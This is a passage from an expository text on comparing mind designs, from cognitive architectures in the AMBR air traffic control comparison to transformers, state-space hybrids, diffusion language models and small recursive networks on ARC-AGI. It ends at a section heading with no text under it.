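The space of possible minds may be too large to sample usefully. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many, so any collection researchers build will be a vanishingly small fraction. Sloman recognised the difficulty but was cautiously optimistic. In 1996 he recommended approaching the space from many directions, and pointed out that even learning that an approach has limited reach is progress.

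Sloman's better answer is to choose sample designs deliberately. He recommends looking for major discontinuities and comparing the designs and requirements on either side of them. Scheutz and Sloman also explored what they call neighbourhoods, starting from one agent and making a specific change to it. Researchers can learn what hunger contributes to a simple agent this way without knowing anything about most other minds. But these conclusions are local, so they do not support claims about what all minds must be like.

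Sloman admits in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that researchers lack a good set of concepts for describing and comparing designs and requirements, and often use the same word in different senses. This problem is more basic than the size of the sample, because without such concepts it is hard to say how well a sample covers the space.

Another objection, that researchers should put their effort into whichever design works best, is less convincing for research than for engineering, because the best design depends on the niche. An experimenter who had tested the simulated agents only without breeding would have dropped hunger as a slight handicap. Scheutz states the objection bluntly in his own review: if we already know the best algorithm for a problem, "one cannot beat the optimal solution". This is often right for an engineer with one well-defined task, and the AI industry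 has roughly followed this approach with transformers.

The objection raises a real problem of fairness. A design that thousands of engineers have refined will probably beat one that a few students built in a year, and the result may reflect the effort more than the design. Scheutz's partial remedy is to compare families of designs across a range of settings. One family is "relatively better" if at least one of its versions beats every version of the other. It is "absolutely better" if it wins at every setting the two share. This guards against bad tuning, but not against a shortage of good ideas about how to develop the weaker design.

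Designers may also fail to produce enough variety because they keep building what they already know. CogAff can be criticized for this, since its layers come from a conjectured history of animal evolution and Sloman worked out its top layer largely by thinking about people. Designers can sometimes depart from familiar models. Catriona Kennedy, one of Sloman's students, built a security system in which several monitors watched the same software and also watched and repaired one another, so that an intruder had to disable all of them at once. Sloman doesn't claim that any mind in nature works like this, but even this design drew partly on animal immune systems.

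Designers can also use artificial evolution to produce part of a design. In another SimAgent experiment, Sloman and Poli used two agents that had to meet. One could move but was blind, and the other could see but not move. Both could send messages made from four labels that initially had no meaning. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the most successful versions of a design and varies them, then evolved rules for using the labels. The agents developed a terse code in which the blind one asked for directions only when necessary. They often cycled through loops of internal states, apparently to keep track of how long ago a message had arrived, whereas the experimenters had thought that a state might stand for an instruction such as "go north".

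Nobody had designed those loops, so evolution added some variety, but people had still chosen the four labels, the types of rule and the definition of success. Evolved designs can also be very hard to understand, and Sloman warns that simulating evolution may not teach us anything about the options or trade-offs, even when the results are impressive.

A simpler way to get more variety is to involve people with different habits. If several groups model the same task, each starting from its own architecture, they will at least not all make the same assumptions. Researchers tried this with ACT-R, Soar and other architectures on a simulated air traffic control task.

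## Four cognitive architectures on one air traffic control task

The US Air Force Research Laboratory organised this comparison around 2000 as a project called Agent-based Modeling and Behavior Representation, or AMBR. The armed forces wanted the simulated people in their war games to behave more like real ones. *Modeling Human Behavior With Integrated Cognitive Architectures* (Gluck, Pew and Young, 2005) describes two earlier projects that did not compare models directly. In one, the Navy paid for several models of human learning, but the money ran out before anyone could compare them. In the other, specialists in working memory answered the same questions about their models, but each had chosen a different task. AMBR gave four teams the same task, and a separate company, BBN Technologies, designed the experiments and collected the human data.

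All four teams were trying to match people, so the project covered only a small part of the range of designs Sloman wanted to explore.

### The controller's job

The player managed a square of airspace on a simulated radar screen, with another controller on each side. When an aircraft approached, the neighbouring controller asked the player to accept it. The player had to reply, wait for the aircraft to make contact, and then welcome it. Departing aircraft needed a similar exchange. Aircraft could also ask to speed up, and the player had to refuse if another aircraft was directly ahead. If the player had not finished dealing with an aircraft before it reached the boundary, the aircraft turned red and went into a holding pattern. The player then received 50 penalty points, plus ten for every minute it stayed red.

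No single step is difficult, but new requests arrive while the player waits for replies to earlier ones, so the player has to keep track of several unfinished exchanges. In the first round, 16 people did the task at three speeds and with two displays. With one display, they had to find the requests by reading three lists of messages. The other display also coloured each aircraft that needed attention, with a different colour for each action.

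### How the four architectures work

ACT-R, which a team from Carnegie Mellon University used, has separate memories for facts and procedures. It stores facts in small records called chunks. Each chunk has an activation, which depends on how the model has used the chunk in the past, how relevant it is to the current goal, and some random noise. In the standard equation, the part that comes from past use is

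*B* = ln(Σ *t*<sub>j</sub><sup>−*d*</sup>),

where *t*<sub>j</sub> is the number of seconds since the *j*th use and *d*, the rate of decay, is usually 0.5. A chunk that the model used once, 16 seconds ago, has a *B* of about −1.4. If the model used it again four seconds ago, *B* is about −0.3. Recall gets slower as activation falls, and fails altogether below a threshold. Noise can also give the wrong chunk the highest activation, in which case the model recalls that one instead. The same quantity therefore produces delays, forgetting and some kinds of mistake.

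ACT-R's procedures are if-then rules. Several rules may fit the current goal, but only one can fire at a time, and a simple mental step typically takes 50 milliseconds. The version in AMBR kept its goals in a stack, so it could put one goal aside, pursue another and then return to the first.

In Soar, by contrast, all rules whose conditions are met fire at the same time. The rules propose and compare operators, which are Soar's units of deliberate action, and Soar then selects one. If the rules don't settle which one, Soar sets up a subgoal to work it out. It saves the result as a new rule, so it won't have to solve the same problem again.

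Soar modelled eyes and hands only sketchily, whereas another architecture, EPIC, specialised in them. Rosbe, Chong and Kieras (2001), in *Modeling with Perceptual and Memory Constraints*, describe how EPIC-Soar combined the two by replacing EPIC's central processor with Soar. They concede that EPIC alone should have been enough for the first round, which required no learning. They chose Soar because it was mature and easier to use, they knew it better, and it had already handled large bodies of knowledge.

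The simulated eye in EPIC-Soar could read an aircraft's name only within half a degree of its point of gaze, but could notice a new aircraft or message anywhere on the screen. Memory was more of a problem, because Soar kept every item until a rule removed it. Rosbe and colleagues therefore applied ACT-R's decaying activation to the items a controller might forget. ACT-R keeps a weak chunk but may fail to retrieve it, while EPIC-Soar deleted the item and had to search the screen for the information again.

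The third architecture was COGNET, short for Cognition as a Network of Tasks, which the company CHI Systems ran on its iGEN software. It keeps a description of the current situation on a "blackboard", a workspace that all its tasks can read. Each task has a condition that triggers it and a priority that can change with the situation. The model attends to the triggered task with the highest priority, but a more urgent task can interrupt it.

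D-COG, the Air Force laboratory's own entry, consisted of several regions that worked in parallel, each under local control, with no central mechanism for choosing what to do. In *Distributed Cognition (DCOG)*, Eggleston and McCreight (2006) describe the memory they designed for a later version as a network of associations in which most knowledge stays dormant until features of the situation activate it. They thought this network would cope better with unfamiliar situations than ACT-R's chunks, which make every fact explicit in units of one size.

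### The first round

BBN gave the teams human results for one set of scenarios to use in adjusting their models, and withheld the results for a second set until after the final contest. Gluck and Young (2001) report in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project* that all four models approximated the averages and trends in the human data, although they handled multitasking differently. Penalties, response times and reported effort rose for both people and models when they had to read the messages, especially at higher speeds.

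The ACT-R model's result came partly from the architecture and partly from the modeller's choices. *A Theory-Based Model of Cognitive Workload and Its Applications* describes a model with only 36 rules that used the default values for ACT-R's built-in settings. Lebiere estimated just two numbers from the human data, one second for a mouse action and half a second for a glance, which is impressively little tuning. But the model's multitasking depended on a rule that detected a new message in another window and interrupted the current goal to read it. Lebiere wrote that rule for this model, and another modeller using ACT-R might have left it out. The result therefore shows that ACT-R can accommodate this kind of multitasking, but not that ACT-R predicts it.

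Lebiere ran the model 48 times, once for each human run. At medium speed with the text display, the model's penalty scores covered almost the same range as people's, apart from two outliers. At high speed they covered much of the human range but were a little too high. Every run used the same model, so the spread came entirely from random variation. The task amplified this variation because a slight delay could cause a missed deadline, and dealing with the missed deadline could cause another.

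The spread in the human scores is hard to interpret. The 16 people may have differed in skill or method, as the people in the sentence-picture experiments did, but the model produced a similar spread without any such differences.

An expert panel that reviewed the round pointed out that nobody had recorded where people looked. Marshall and Bartels (2005), in *Cross-Validation of Indicators of Cognitive Workload*, repeated the task with 16 new participants and tracked their eyes. The earlier findings about human performance held up, and the eye tracking showed that people scanned the screen differently depending on the display and the speed. Penalties and response times had not revealed this, so a model could have matched both without scanning the screen as people did.

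Marshall and Bartels also describe a simpler case, in which two other researchers built eight models of how people search a screen for a letter. Search times ruled out six of them. The other two fitted the times extremely well, but eye movements showed that they needed changes, for example to account for people sometimes taking in more than one item at a glance.

### Learning which requests to accept

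After a technical round that adapted the software to a military standard, the project moved on to learning. Gluck and Pew, in *The AMBR Model Comparison Project*, describe an experiment in which aircraft asked to change altitude and the controller had to learn which requests to accept. The right answer depended on three properties, each with two values: the size of the aircraft, the turbulence and the fuel remaining. There were three kinds of category, taken from a classic 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins. These rules illustrate them:

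| Size | Turbulence | Fuel | One property decides | Rule with exceptions | No simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | High | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Small | Low | Low | Accept | **Reject** | Reject |
| Small | High | High | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| Small | High | Low | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Large | Low | High | Reject | **Accept** | Reject |
| Large | Low | Low | Reject | Reject | Accept |
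| Large | High | High | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Large | High | Low | Reject | Reject | Reject |

In the first kind, size alone determines the answer. In the second, size gives the right answer for six of the eight combinations, and the learner has to remember the two exceptions (in bold). In the third, changing any one property reverses the answer, so someone who knows only two of the three properties can only guess.

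BBN randomly assigned 90 people to nine conditions, ten to each, which combined the three kinds of category with three workloads. Everyone had an hour of training on the mechanics, followed by eight ten-minute scenarios with 16 altitude requests in each. Depending on the workload, they also had to hand over 0, 12 or 16 aircraft per scenario. BBN recorded errors and response times on both jobs and collected workload ratings from both people and models. It asked only the people whether they had discovered a rule.

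Some of the architectures had no way of learning categories before this round, so their teams had to add one. The EPIC-Soar team reused SCA, an existing Soar model that learns general rules first and more specific ones with practice. For a new case, it uses the most specific rule that fits. Eggleston and McCreight's design for D-COG also prioritizes the most specific hypothesis, so it could learn "accept small aircraft" and then add exceptions. ACT-R can learn categories differently, by storing past requests with their outcomes and recalling the most similar one.

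With enough practice, any of these methods could produce correct answers for all eight combinations. The learning curves offer more evidence because the methods may produce different mistakes during learning. But the teams had the human learning curves while building their models, so Gluck and Pew expected the models to fit those curves fairly well.

The experiment therefore ended with a transfer test, whose human results were withheld from the teams beforehand. Such a test can distinguish between models that fit the learning data equally well. For example, a controller might meet a medium-sized aircraft after seeing only large and small ones. A model that recalls similar cases might treat it like whichever size is closer, while a model whose rules mention only "large" and "small" would need some other way to decide. Gluck and Pew's summary, which announced a conference session on the results,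 does not give the individual models' scores on the learning data or the transfer test.

### What a good fit is worth

Four different mechanisms had approximated the same averages in the first round. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more accounts of how a system works. Underdetermination is common in research on categories. J. David Smith and John Paul Minda (2000) reviewed 30 sets of results from one popular category-learning task and found that mathematical versions of several rival theories fitted the average responses equally well.

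In the best-known general criticism, *How Persuasive Is a Good Fit?* (2000), Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit is weak evidence unless we also know what the theory could not have fitted. Suppose people make errors on 25% of requests, and two models both produce exactly 25%. This match is very weak evidence for a model that could have produced any figure from 0 to 100% with different settings, and stronger evidence for one that could only have produced figures between 20 and 30%.

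Even the second model's prediction is hardly tested if the measurements are so noisy that the true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 45%. Roberts and Pashler also asked whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory. A model that predicts more errors under a heavier workload is unlikely to be wrong, but almost any other model would predict the same. Much of the agreement in AMBR's first round was of this kind, since few people would expect a controller to do better with less time and a harder display.

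Held-out tests address part of the criticism. A modeller who has seen the results can keep adjusting the model until it matches even their chance features, which usually makes it worse at predicting new data. Jastrzembski and Gluck's *A Formal Comparison of Model Variants for Performance Prediction* therefore lists complexity, generalisability and predictive ability alongside fit as things to consider, and Taatgen and Anderson also ask for simplicity and prediction.

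A held-out test provides stronger evidence for a model when it differs more from the scenarios used to develop the model. The hidden scenarios in AMBR's first round required the same range of behaviour as the ones the teams had worked with, so a model could do well on them without capturing much about how people would handle an unfamiliar job. The transfer test was more demanding in principle. But two models with different mechanisms can make the same correct prediction, in which case a held-out test can't distinguish between them.

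Lebiere, Gonzalez and Warwick (2010) later edited a collection of papers that grew out of another comparison, and proposed the same approach as a way to reunite AI and cognitive science. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) reports that there is still substantial debate about whether cognitive models are constrained tightly enough and how far they generalise.

### NASA's models of pilots

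Between about 2001 and 2004, NASA ran a comparison with a looser design. *A Cross-Model Comparison of Human Performance Modeling Tools Applied to Aviation Safety* (Leiden and Best, 2005) describes how five teams modelled airline pilots, each with its own choice of tool. Two used ACT-R, and the others used Air MIDAS, D-OMAR and A-SA. The teams first modelled pilots taxiing at Chicago's O'Hare airport in poor visibility, a task on which crews in a simulator had made 12 major errors in 54 trials. Then they modelled approaches to Santa Barbara airport, with and without a display that showed the terrain clearly in any weather.

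For the second task, NASA supplied eye-tracking data, which AMBR's first round had lacked. But for the taxiing task, NASA gave the teams an analysis of the crews' errors so that each team could concentrate on the errors its tool represented best. This was sensible for learning about the errors, but it made the models harder to compare because a team could avoid the cases that would have exposed its tool's weaknesses.

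The two ACT-R teams used different versions of the architecture. One used version 5.0, which had dropped the goal stack because people don't remember their goals perfectly. The other wanted its simulated pilot to learn which displays were worth looking at, so it put back parts of the older system, which let success or failure on a small goal affect the larger goal it served. A result from ACT-R may therefore depend on the version as well as on the rules the modeller wrote.

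### The Common Model of Cognition

ACT-R and Soar still differ in many ways. Jones, Lebiere and Crossman found that the two sometimes had extreme and opposite constraints, which affected timing and error rates, and thought the human mind probably lies somewhere in between. But the two also have much in common, and in 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what the architectures share in *A Standard Model of the Mind*. Researchers now call their model the Common Model of Cognition. It draws on ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, a newer architecture that Rosenbloom built on general methods for reasoning with probabilities.

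The Common Model has five main parts: perception, movement, working memory, a long-term memory for facts, and a long-term memory for procedures. Working memory connects the other four. Many processes can run at the same time, but the procedural memory selects only one deliberate action per cycle. Each cycle takes about 50 milliseconds in a person. Planning and other complex thought consist of long sequences of these cycles. Learning happens automatically as the system works.

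The three groups that arrived at this design were far from independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence that it is right. Laird and Rosenbloom developed Soar with Allen Newell at Carnegie Mellon, where John Anderson developed ACT-R. Rosenbloom then built Sigma. Ideas also passed between the architectures. EPIC-Soar's forgetting came from ACT-R, and Leiden and Best note that ACT-R 5.0 incorporated parts of EPIC's account of the eyes and hands. Soar originally kept all its long-term knowledge in rules, and a separate memory for facts was added only later.

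Borrowing doesn't make the shared features wrong, since researchers may copy an idea because it works. Andrea Stocco and colleagues (2021) tested the Common Model on brain scans of 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They matched its parts to regions of the brain and measured how well its connections predicted the influence of one region on another. The Common Model fit the data better than six alternative layouts on every task. This is useful evidence because brain scans had played little part in the design of Soar or Sigma. However, the study only compared how well the layouts fit, and the six alternatives were fairly simple.

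Even if the Common Model is right about people, it may not describe intelligence in general. Its designers were trying to explain human thought, so they would probably have included a bottleneck that people have, a central mechanism that chooses one action at a time, even if other minds don't need it. D-COG is slight evidence that the bottleneck is optional, because it approximated the human trends in air traffic control without one. Systems whose designers neither started from Newell's work nor tried to copy people would provide a better test.

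## What different neural network designs do well and badly

Most engineers who design language models are not trying to explain human thought. They can isolate the effect of a design better than the teams in the air traffic control project could, because they can train two networks on the same text and change little except the architecture. The standard architecture is the transformer. Alternatives store earlier text differently, generate text in a different order, or revise an answer many times before giving it.

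### Looking back or keeping a summary

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and the better the match, the more that earlier token's value counts in the result. This operation, called attention, lets a transformer fetch a detail from anywhere in the text, but the network has to store the keys and values of all the tokens, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about half a million comparisons, and one of 2,000 takes about two million.

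A state-space model keeps a state instead, a block of numbers whose size never changes. When the token *x*<sub>i</sub> arrives, the model combines it with the old state,

*S*<sub>i</sub> = *u*(*S*<sub>i−1</sub>, *x*<sub>i</sub>),

and predicts the next token from *S*<sub>i</sub> alone. This saves a great deal of memory. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that one layer with full attention stores 512 megabytes for a text of about 32,000 tokens, while one of their layers with a fixed-size state stores about one.

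A fixed-size state puts a hard limit on how much a model can copy. Suppose a model must read a string of As and Bs and then repeat it, and its state holds three bits, so it can be in 2³ = 8 states. There are 16 strings of four letters, so some of them must leave the model in the same state. It can write only one string from each state, so it can copy at most eight of the 16. With ten letters, it can copy at most eight of 1,024 strings, which is less than 1%.

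Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved the general rule that, with *D* letters and |*S*| possible states, the model can copy at most a fraction |*S*|/*D*<sup>*L*</sup> of the strings of length *L*. Training cannot get round this limit, because the proof holds for any update rule *u*. But real states are much larger than three bits. As Jelassi and colleagues point out, 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so the proof leaves open whether real models fail on texts of ordinary length.

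A transformer can copy a long string by finding where the last few letters it wrote appear in the original, then writing the letter that follows them. Suppose it is copying BANDANA and has just written BAN. BAN appears once in the original, followed by D, so the next letter is D. Matching only two letters would not be enough, because AN appears twice, once before D and once before A. Jelassi and colleagues showed that a transformer with two layers can do this. For random strings, the number of letters it has to match grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

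### The copying experiments

Jelassi and colleagues then trained transformers and Mamba, a well-known state-space model, with about 160 million weights each. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. In another test, the networks were trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens perfectly, then tested on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero on strings only slightly longer than those in training. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one with a special way of encoding positions was almost perfect at 1,000 tokens.

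That transformer was apparently matching about five tokens at a time. When Jelassi and colleagues made a sequence of up to four tokens occur twice in a string, its accuracy hardly changed, but it dropped when the repeated sequence had five or more.

The same weakness appeared in language models trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave each model a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. When the book had 70 names or more, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both had learned from the same text, and the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting it than transformers of the same size.

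Mamba did well when it was given the search target in advance. In one experiment, the networks had to find a short sequence in a string and report what followed it. When the sequence was given after the string, Mamba did poorly on strings longer than the ones it had trained on. When the sequence was given first, Mamba only had to hold it in its state until the match appeared, and it handled longer strings perfectly.

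Jelassi and colleagues think people process language more like state-space models do. People remember very little of an exact sequence, but they can translate a whole novel if they can look back at it. People and these models seem to have similar weaknesses, but quite different processes could produce them.

### Hybrid designs

Transformers have trouble tracking something that changes many times. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and someone keeps swapping the cups. One way to follow the ball is to remember its position and update it after each swap. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions in complexity theory it cannot follow an arbitrarily long series of swaps if it has to answer immediately, though it can if it writes down the position after each swap. Mamba has the same limitation because its update rule is too simple, but some other networks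 with a fixed-size state do not.

Merrill and colleagues tested this with small networks and tasks written as computer code. They compared a transformer, a network called Gated DeltaNet that updates a fixed-size state, and a hybrid with both kinds of layer. When the task was to follow a series of swaps, the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of swaps rose, while the other two stayed near perfect. When the task was to fetch one entry from a list of 128 zeros and ones, Gated DeltaNet got 68% right, against 50% for guessing, and the other two were near perfect. Only the hybrid kept doing well on a third task, in which the network had to follow a series of swaps to find out which entry to fetch.

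The team also built a hybrid language model, Olmo Hybrid, and compared it with Olmo 3, a transformer of almost the same size, about 7 billion weights. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers can look back only 4,096 tokens, and the hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers in their place. The data and most of the settings stayed the same. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer tokens of training text to reach Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After a second stage of training, it was ahead in every group of tests:

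| Type of test | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General questions | 71.3 | 73.6 |

The reason the hybrid does better is less clear. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a network that can perform more kinds of computation learns more from the same text. But a version of Gated DeltaNet they tried with a more restricted update rule got only about 22% right after 128 swaps, and hybrids built from it still predicted ordinary text about as well as other hybrids. The ability to follow swaps may therefore have little to do with the hybrid's advantage.

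Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, examined which words account for the hybrid model's advantage. On average, Olmo Hybrid gave the correct token 3.9% more probability than Olmo 3 did when the token was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word, such as "the" or "of". The advantage almost disappeared when the token completed a long phrase that had already occurred in the text, because attention alone is enough to copy a phrase.

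They also compared three smaller models. A transformer and a pure Gated DeltaNet predicted text about equally well overall, but as in the experiments on people, the average hid two different patterns. Gated DeltaNet was better at predicting content words that it could not copy from earlier in the text. But when a token completed a five-token sequence that had appeared earlier, Gated DeltaNet gave the correct token roughly 10–18% less probability than the models with attention did.

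Hybrids do better than transformers on some tasks and worse on others. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) tested networks of about 150 million weights on a task like the one in which Mamba had to find a sequence and report what followed. Hybrids learned it from less data than transformers, and from about a tenth as much as state-space models. They also handled much longer strings than they had trained on. But transformers were better at reporting a token's position in the string. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds by mathematical analysis that a state-space model matches a transformer on some learning problems while using less memory, but has to be exponentially wider on others.

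### Language models that fill in the blanks

All these models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and can fill them in any order. In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights. For each piece of training text, they picked a random fraction between 0 and 1, hid about that share of the tokens, and trained the network to restore them from the remaining tokens on either side. To write an answer, LLaDA predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps the predictions with the highest probability, blanks out the rest and predicts again. With eight blanks and four rounds, it would keep two more tokens each round.

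LLaDA is a transformer, though its attention also covers later tokens. Comparing it with an ordinary language model therefore mostly means comparing the order in which they generate text and the training that goes with it.

The order in which a model predicts text should matter for the reversal curse, a problem in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A". Training a left-to-right model on a poem many times trains it to predict the second line from the first, but not the first from the second. Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems and asked three models for either the following line or the preceding one.

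| Model | Following line correct (%) | Preceding line correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's forward and backward scores are much closer together, as its training would suggest, but mostly because it did much worse going forwards. Going backwards, it beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 points, or about 22 of the 496 pairs. The models also learned from different texts, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the order in which they write.

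In a better-controlled comparison at a smaller size, Nie and colleagues gave a left-to-right model with a billion weights the same layout and training data as a small LLaDA. In this and some larger comparisons, the two methods did about equally well overall on six standard tests. So writing from left to right does not seem necessary for the general abilities of language models.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) have since scaled diffusion models to 100 billion weights in *LLaDA2.0*. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) acknowledges that the original LLaDA trailed strong left-to-right models of its day. It also cites evidence that diffusion models do better than left-to-right ones when text is scarce and must be reused repeatedly in training. The left-to-right models in the poem test, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are now old, so their scores are not a good guide to how today's models perform.

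### Small networks on ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2025, two research groups tried running a tiny network many times over the same problem instead of building a larger model. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

The Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025. Its 27 million weights were divided between a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", a design inspired by the different timescales on which the brain works. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the puzzles.

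Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, replaced both parts with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, more than several large language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), TRM keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times using the puzzle and the draft, then uses them to revise the draft, and repeats this cycle up to 16 times.

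ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested how much HRM's planner and worker contributed to its performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran an ablation, removing or replacing one part of the system at a time to see what changed. When they replaced the planner and worker with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without tuning it for the task, the score was within about five points of HRM's.

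Much more of the gain came from a loop that feeds the network's answer back in for revision. The loop received little attention in Sapient's paper. One round of revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. The loop mattered most during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass in the test.

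HRM also trained on the example pairs from the test puzzles themselves, along with rotated, flipped and recoloured copies, and learned to associate each puzzle with a code. In the test it received only the code and the new grid, so it could not attempt a puzzle whose code was new to it. When ARC Prize removed the 560 other puzzles from the training set, leaving only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, the score fell from 41% to 31%. Most of HRM's success therefore came from training on the test puzzles' examples. This wasn't cheating, because the answers stayed hidden, but it is a different task from that of a language model that reads the examples once and then answers.

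Small recursive networks have improved since. The best one in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2, with two attempts per puzzle. Repeated passes helped a lot with Sudoku and mazes, but on ARC-AGI-1 a network without them was already competitive. Large language models are now far ahead on ARC-AGI-2, the harder benchmark. The online book *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports scores of 70–80% for the leading ones, and newer models may have passed that.

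### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

To find out what a design contributes, researchers have to hold training data, compute, tuning effort, and test conditions constant. Few of the comparisons above hold all four constant.

LLaDA, for example, scored 70.5 on a set of Chinese exams, against 51.7 for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Nie and colleagues suspect that differences in training data explain such gaps. Matching the number of weights isn't enough to make a comparison fair. HRM was the same size as the transformer that replaced its parts, but it did more computing with its weights, and ARC Prize thinks this may account for some of HRM's small lead.

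Test conditions can considerably change the measured difference between two designs. Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid beat Olmo 3 by 14.1 points on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, but they had adapted the two models to long texts by different methods. When they used Olmo 3's method for both, the hybrid's lead was 6.0 points. They give no score for Olmo 3 with the hybrid's newer method, so the other eight points may have little to do with the hybrid design.

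Tuning is the hardest factor to equalise. Most of Olmo Hybrid's settings came from Olmo 3, the transformer it was compared with. This probably favoured the transformer, though the team also tried many versions of the hybrid at small sizes and kept the best. When the team later trained both models as assistants, it again used a procedure and examples developed mainly for Olmo 3. The hybrid then scored 10% on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 20% for the transformer. Merrill and colleagues expect that examples chosen for the hybrid would narrow the gap, which would mean that training both models identically put the hybrid at a disadvantage.

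*What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* makes two comparisons. The first trains each network with the procedure its designers developed, so engineers can see which complete system works best. The second changes only the design, so researchers can measure what it contributes.

A name like "transformer" covers many designs. Mamba did much worse than every transformer tested at copying long strings. But in the task used by Pantazopoulos and colleagues, its successor, Mamba-2, did better on long strings than a transformer with the most common position encoding. This is a reason to compare several designs from each family, as Scheutz proposed for simulated agents.

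### Chips, scale and data

Researchers can only compare designs that somebody could afford to train. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea often wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by 1989, but deep networks did not become popular until the 2010s, after people began training them on graphics chips made for video games. These chips do many multiplications at once, which is what neural networks need. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, and a year later researchers did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

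Transformers suit graphics chips because they can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Older networks with a fixed-size state had to process them one at a time, and newer ones became competitive partly because their inventors simplified the update rule so the chips could run it in parallel. This fits Hooker's argument but doesn't prove it, since parallel training might be an advantage on any plausible chip. To show that a better design lost, someone would have to build hardware that suits it, and a new chip costs tens of millions of dollars.

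Software can also make a design look worse than it is. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid scored much lower as an assistant unless they switched off two optimisations in the program that ran it. Anyone testing it with the usual settings could easily have blamed the design for the low scores. Switching off the optimisations made the model slower than Olmo 3, though later improvements to the program recovered much of the speed.

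Many researchers think these differences matter less than the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Merrill and colleagues' own measurements give this view some support. They fitted the formula

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

to networks of each design, where *L* is the error in predicting text, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is now the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β determine how fast the error falls as a model grows or gets more text. They did not differ reliably between designs. The clear difference was in *B*, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. With β at 0.22, and everything else equal, the transformer needs about 1.8 times as much text to reach the same error. The team's full projections range from 1.3 times for models with a billion weights to 1.9 times for models with 70 billion.

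This saving is valuable, but a developer with more text and computing power can make up for lacking it. Qwen 3 8B, an ordinary transformer, trained on 36 trillion tokens, six times as many as Olmo Hybrid. It scored 67 in mathematics and 46 in programming, while the hybrid scored 55 and 32. The quality of Qwen's training text may also have helped.

The argument from scale works much better for average performance than for particular abilities. In the phone book test, for example, a transformer beat a Mamba model almost seven times its size. More training text might have helped Mamba use its state better, but once a string contains more information than the state can hold, the network needs a larger state or some way to look back at the string.

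## Looking inside networks that give the same answers

When two networks get every answer right, researchers can't tell them apart by their scores and have to look at what happens inside. They have done this very thoroughly for modular addition, in which the count starts again after a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer did modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues then reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a slightly different transformer, trained on the same task and just as accurate, used another algorithm. They called Nanda's algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. Other researchers have since argued that the two are really the same algorithm.

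### The clock algorithm

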